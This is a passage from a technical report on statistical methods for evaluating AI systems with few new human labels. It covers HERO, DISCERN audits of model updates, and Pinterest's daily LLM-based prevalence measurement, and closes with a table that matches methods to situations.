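HERO's second step reduces random error using features that the old and new rounds share, such as prompt features. If the new sample happens to contain too many prompts of a kind associated with defects, the method adjusts for the imbalance. For the 3D-object data, it used defect predictions from GPT-5.

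The expert's defect rate in those data was about 24%. With expert labels for 10% of the historical objects, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.0% | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Dawid-Skene, which estimates labellers' accuracy from the new round alone | 12.0% | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Labellers' accuracy from past expert-graded objects only | 6.9% | 12.1 | 20.9 |
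| HERO, first step | 30.2% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| HERO, both steps | 28.8% | 6.4 | 8.0 |

HERO was closest on average, but it overestimated the defect rate and varied much more than the majority vote. An evaluator would still need expert labels to detect a change of one or two points.

The method requires every current labeller to have worked in an earlier round and to be about as accurate as before. It also assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently. If they all miss the same subtle defect, their agreement will look like evidence that the object is good.

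HERO suits a new model whose outputs have no reusable labels. It could also be combined with coordination if different labellers graded the retained and fresh outputs, although this appears untested. The evaluator could use the expert labels on retained outputs to learn how reliable each labeller is, and correct the ordinary labels on fresh outputs accordingly.

### Paying only for disagreements between two versions

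Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know whether an update made a system worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents an audit, DISCERN, that tests for this without estimating either version's failure rate. It runs both versions on the same inputs. When their answers match, both are right or both are wrong, so a label would add no information about the difference between them.

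Suppose the company updates a filter that decides whether a message asks for medical advice. The old and new versions disagree on 20,000 of a million messages, or 2%, so their accuracy can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the evaluator can tolerate a 3-point drop, the evaluator can approve the update without any labels.

If the limit is 1 point, people label a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose they label 400, and the old version is right on 220 and the new one on 180. The new version is right on 40 fewer, or 10% of the sample. Across all messages, this makes it 0.2 percentage points worse, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. A random sample of 400 messages from the whole million would contain about eight disagreements.

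DISCERN uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them, so labelling can stop as soon as the result is clear. An LLM judge may help choose which disagreements to label, because the estimate corrects for each one's chance of selection. But the choice can't depend on the outcome, so sending an input to a labeller because a user complained about the answer would invalidate the guarantee.

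Balachandran tested the audit on 785 pairs of model versions. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates in the main analysis needed no labels. The 163 with too many disagreements for a quick pass needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling. The audit detected 98.6% of deliberately introduced accuracy drops of at least 2 points and raised no false alarms.

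A separate comparison shows why it matters which inputs are labelled. For 29 acceptable updates with disagreement rates between 1% and 20%, DISCERN needed a median of 70 labels, while uniform labelling needed 2,098. A method based on prediction-powered inference needed 2,845 because it still spread labels over all the inputs. Balachandran adapted that method for the comparison because no existing version addressed this question.

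These guarantees do not cover judged, open-ended text. They require that two identical predictions always receive the same score, with nothing else about the input affecting the comparison, and a judge's verdict may not meet this condition. Two versions of the assistant will also rarely write exactly the same long answer, so nearly every output would count as a disagreement and coordination would save little. Treating similar answers as identical would not fix this, because their correct labels may differ.

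Balachandran extends part of the theory to numerical outputs whose scores change smoothly, but leaves open-ended text as an unsolved problem. The language models in the tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters and performed classification tasks.

An evaluator of a chat assistant can still use DISCERN for the classifiers around it, such as topic classifiers and safety filters. DISCERN also works for a pass/fail LLM judge if human verdicts are the standard, since the judge is then a classifier too. Old human labels remain useful because the right verdict on a stored output does not depend on the judge's version. The evaluator should select disagreements first and then check whether any already have labels. However, the evaluator cannot estimate the assistant's overall failure rate from labels collected only for disagreements, because the other outputs had no chance of selection.

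### Measuring prevalence daily with LLM labels

Another option is to make new labels so cheap that reuse matters less. Pinterest uses an LLM to label the daily samples that Dobi and colleagues describe, then estimates the share of views that go to content violating each policy. It has run this system for more than a year.

The company reports that its system labels items about 15 times faster than human reviewers, at less than a tenth of the cost. In a separate comparison, the cost per 1,000 labels was about 95% lower. The system processes more than a million items a day, roughly 100 times what human reviewers could handle. Typical samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy, enough to detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% relative to the policy's average.

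Because the samples favour content with high risk scores, they contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size based on views alone.

People still check the LLM. Before the company starts measuring a new policy, it compares the LLM's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. It then sends a random part of each daily sample to people to detect changes in the LLM's errors. False alarms need particular attention when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports will be false.

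Coordination is less valuable when labels are cheap. Reusing 1,000 human labels saves $2,000 if each label costs $2, but only $100 if the price is 95% lower. Coordination would then be more useful for the smaller set of outputs that people check.

Pinterest's posts also last longer than the assistant's outputs, since people can view the same post on many days. The company ranks posts by a random number and a sampling weight, much as Ohlsson's exponential sampling does. Keeping each post's random number from day to day would coordinate the samples, and human labels could carry over while the policy stayed the same. But Pinterest averages its results over a week, and repeated posts would make that average less precise.

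The company already reuses its daily LLM labels in another way. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides posts into groups by their score from a cheaper model. The daily labels show the rate at which posts in each group belong to a category, such as AI-generated content. To estimate the category's prevalence in a product experiment, the system reweights by score group instead of by topic, multiplying each group's rate by its share of views in the experiment and adding up the results.

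The system covers about 100 experiments a day and needs no additional labels. In about 300 audits, its 95% confidence intervals contained the estimate from direct LLM labelling 92% of the time. That estimate also has sampling error, so even a perfect system would score somewhat below 95%.

In one experiment that filtered out certain content, the reweighted estimate of prevalence fell by 27%, while the estimate from direct labelling fell by 19%. Xu and colleagues also warn that the same score can mean different things in different settings. For example, a post with a given score may be more likely to be AI-generated if it is about art than if it is about home decor. An evaluator who reuses one calibration for every topic could miss such differences, and a few direct labels in each important topic would help reveal them.

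### Which method fits which situation

If the old and new windows overlap and the old labels are still valid, coordination is the natural starting point because it requires no assumption about failure rates. An LLM judge can then make the estimate more precise. Reweighting is most useful as a quick forecast before new labels arrive. All of these methods still require some new human grading for a new model's open-ended answers.

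| Situation | Method | What it relies on | New human labels | Use with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows overlap | Coordination | Known inclusion probabilities and valid old labels | Fresh outputs only | – |
| Valid old labels are in the window but not in the new sample | Composite estimator | Known inclusion probabilities in both draws | None beyond the new sample | Yes, adds the spare labels |
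| Only the mix of traffic has changed | Reweighting | Unchanged failure rates within each kind of traffic | None, apart from a check sample | Yes, as a forecast or to correct chance imbalances |
| Too many new outputs for people to grade | LLM judge with human correction | Unchanged judge errors, or current human labels | A small set from each new model | Yes, the coordinated sample provides current labels |
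| Labellers differ in quality and no expert is available | HERO | Unchanged labeller accuracy | Ordinary labels, but no expert ones | Possibly, but untested |
| A classifier, filter or pass/fail judge has a new version | DISCERN | Identical predictions receive identical scores | A sample of disagreements, or none | Yes, for looking up existing labels |
| Rare problems need daily measurement | Probability sampling with LLM labels | Regular checks of the LLM's errors | A small daily check sample | Yes, for the human-checked part if items persist |
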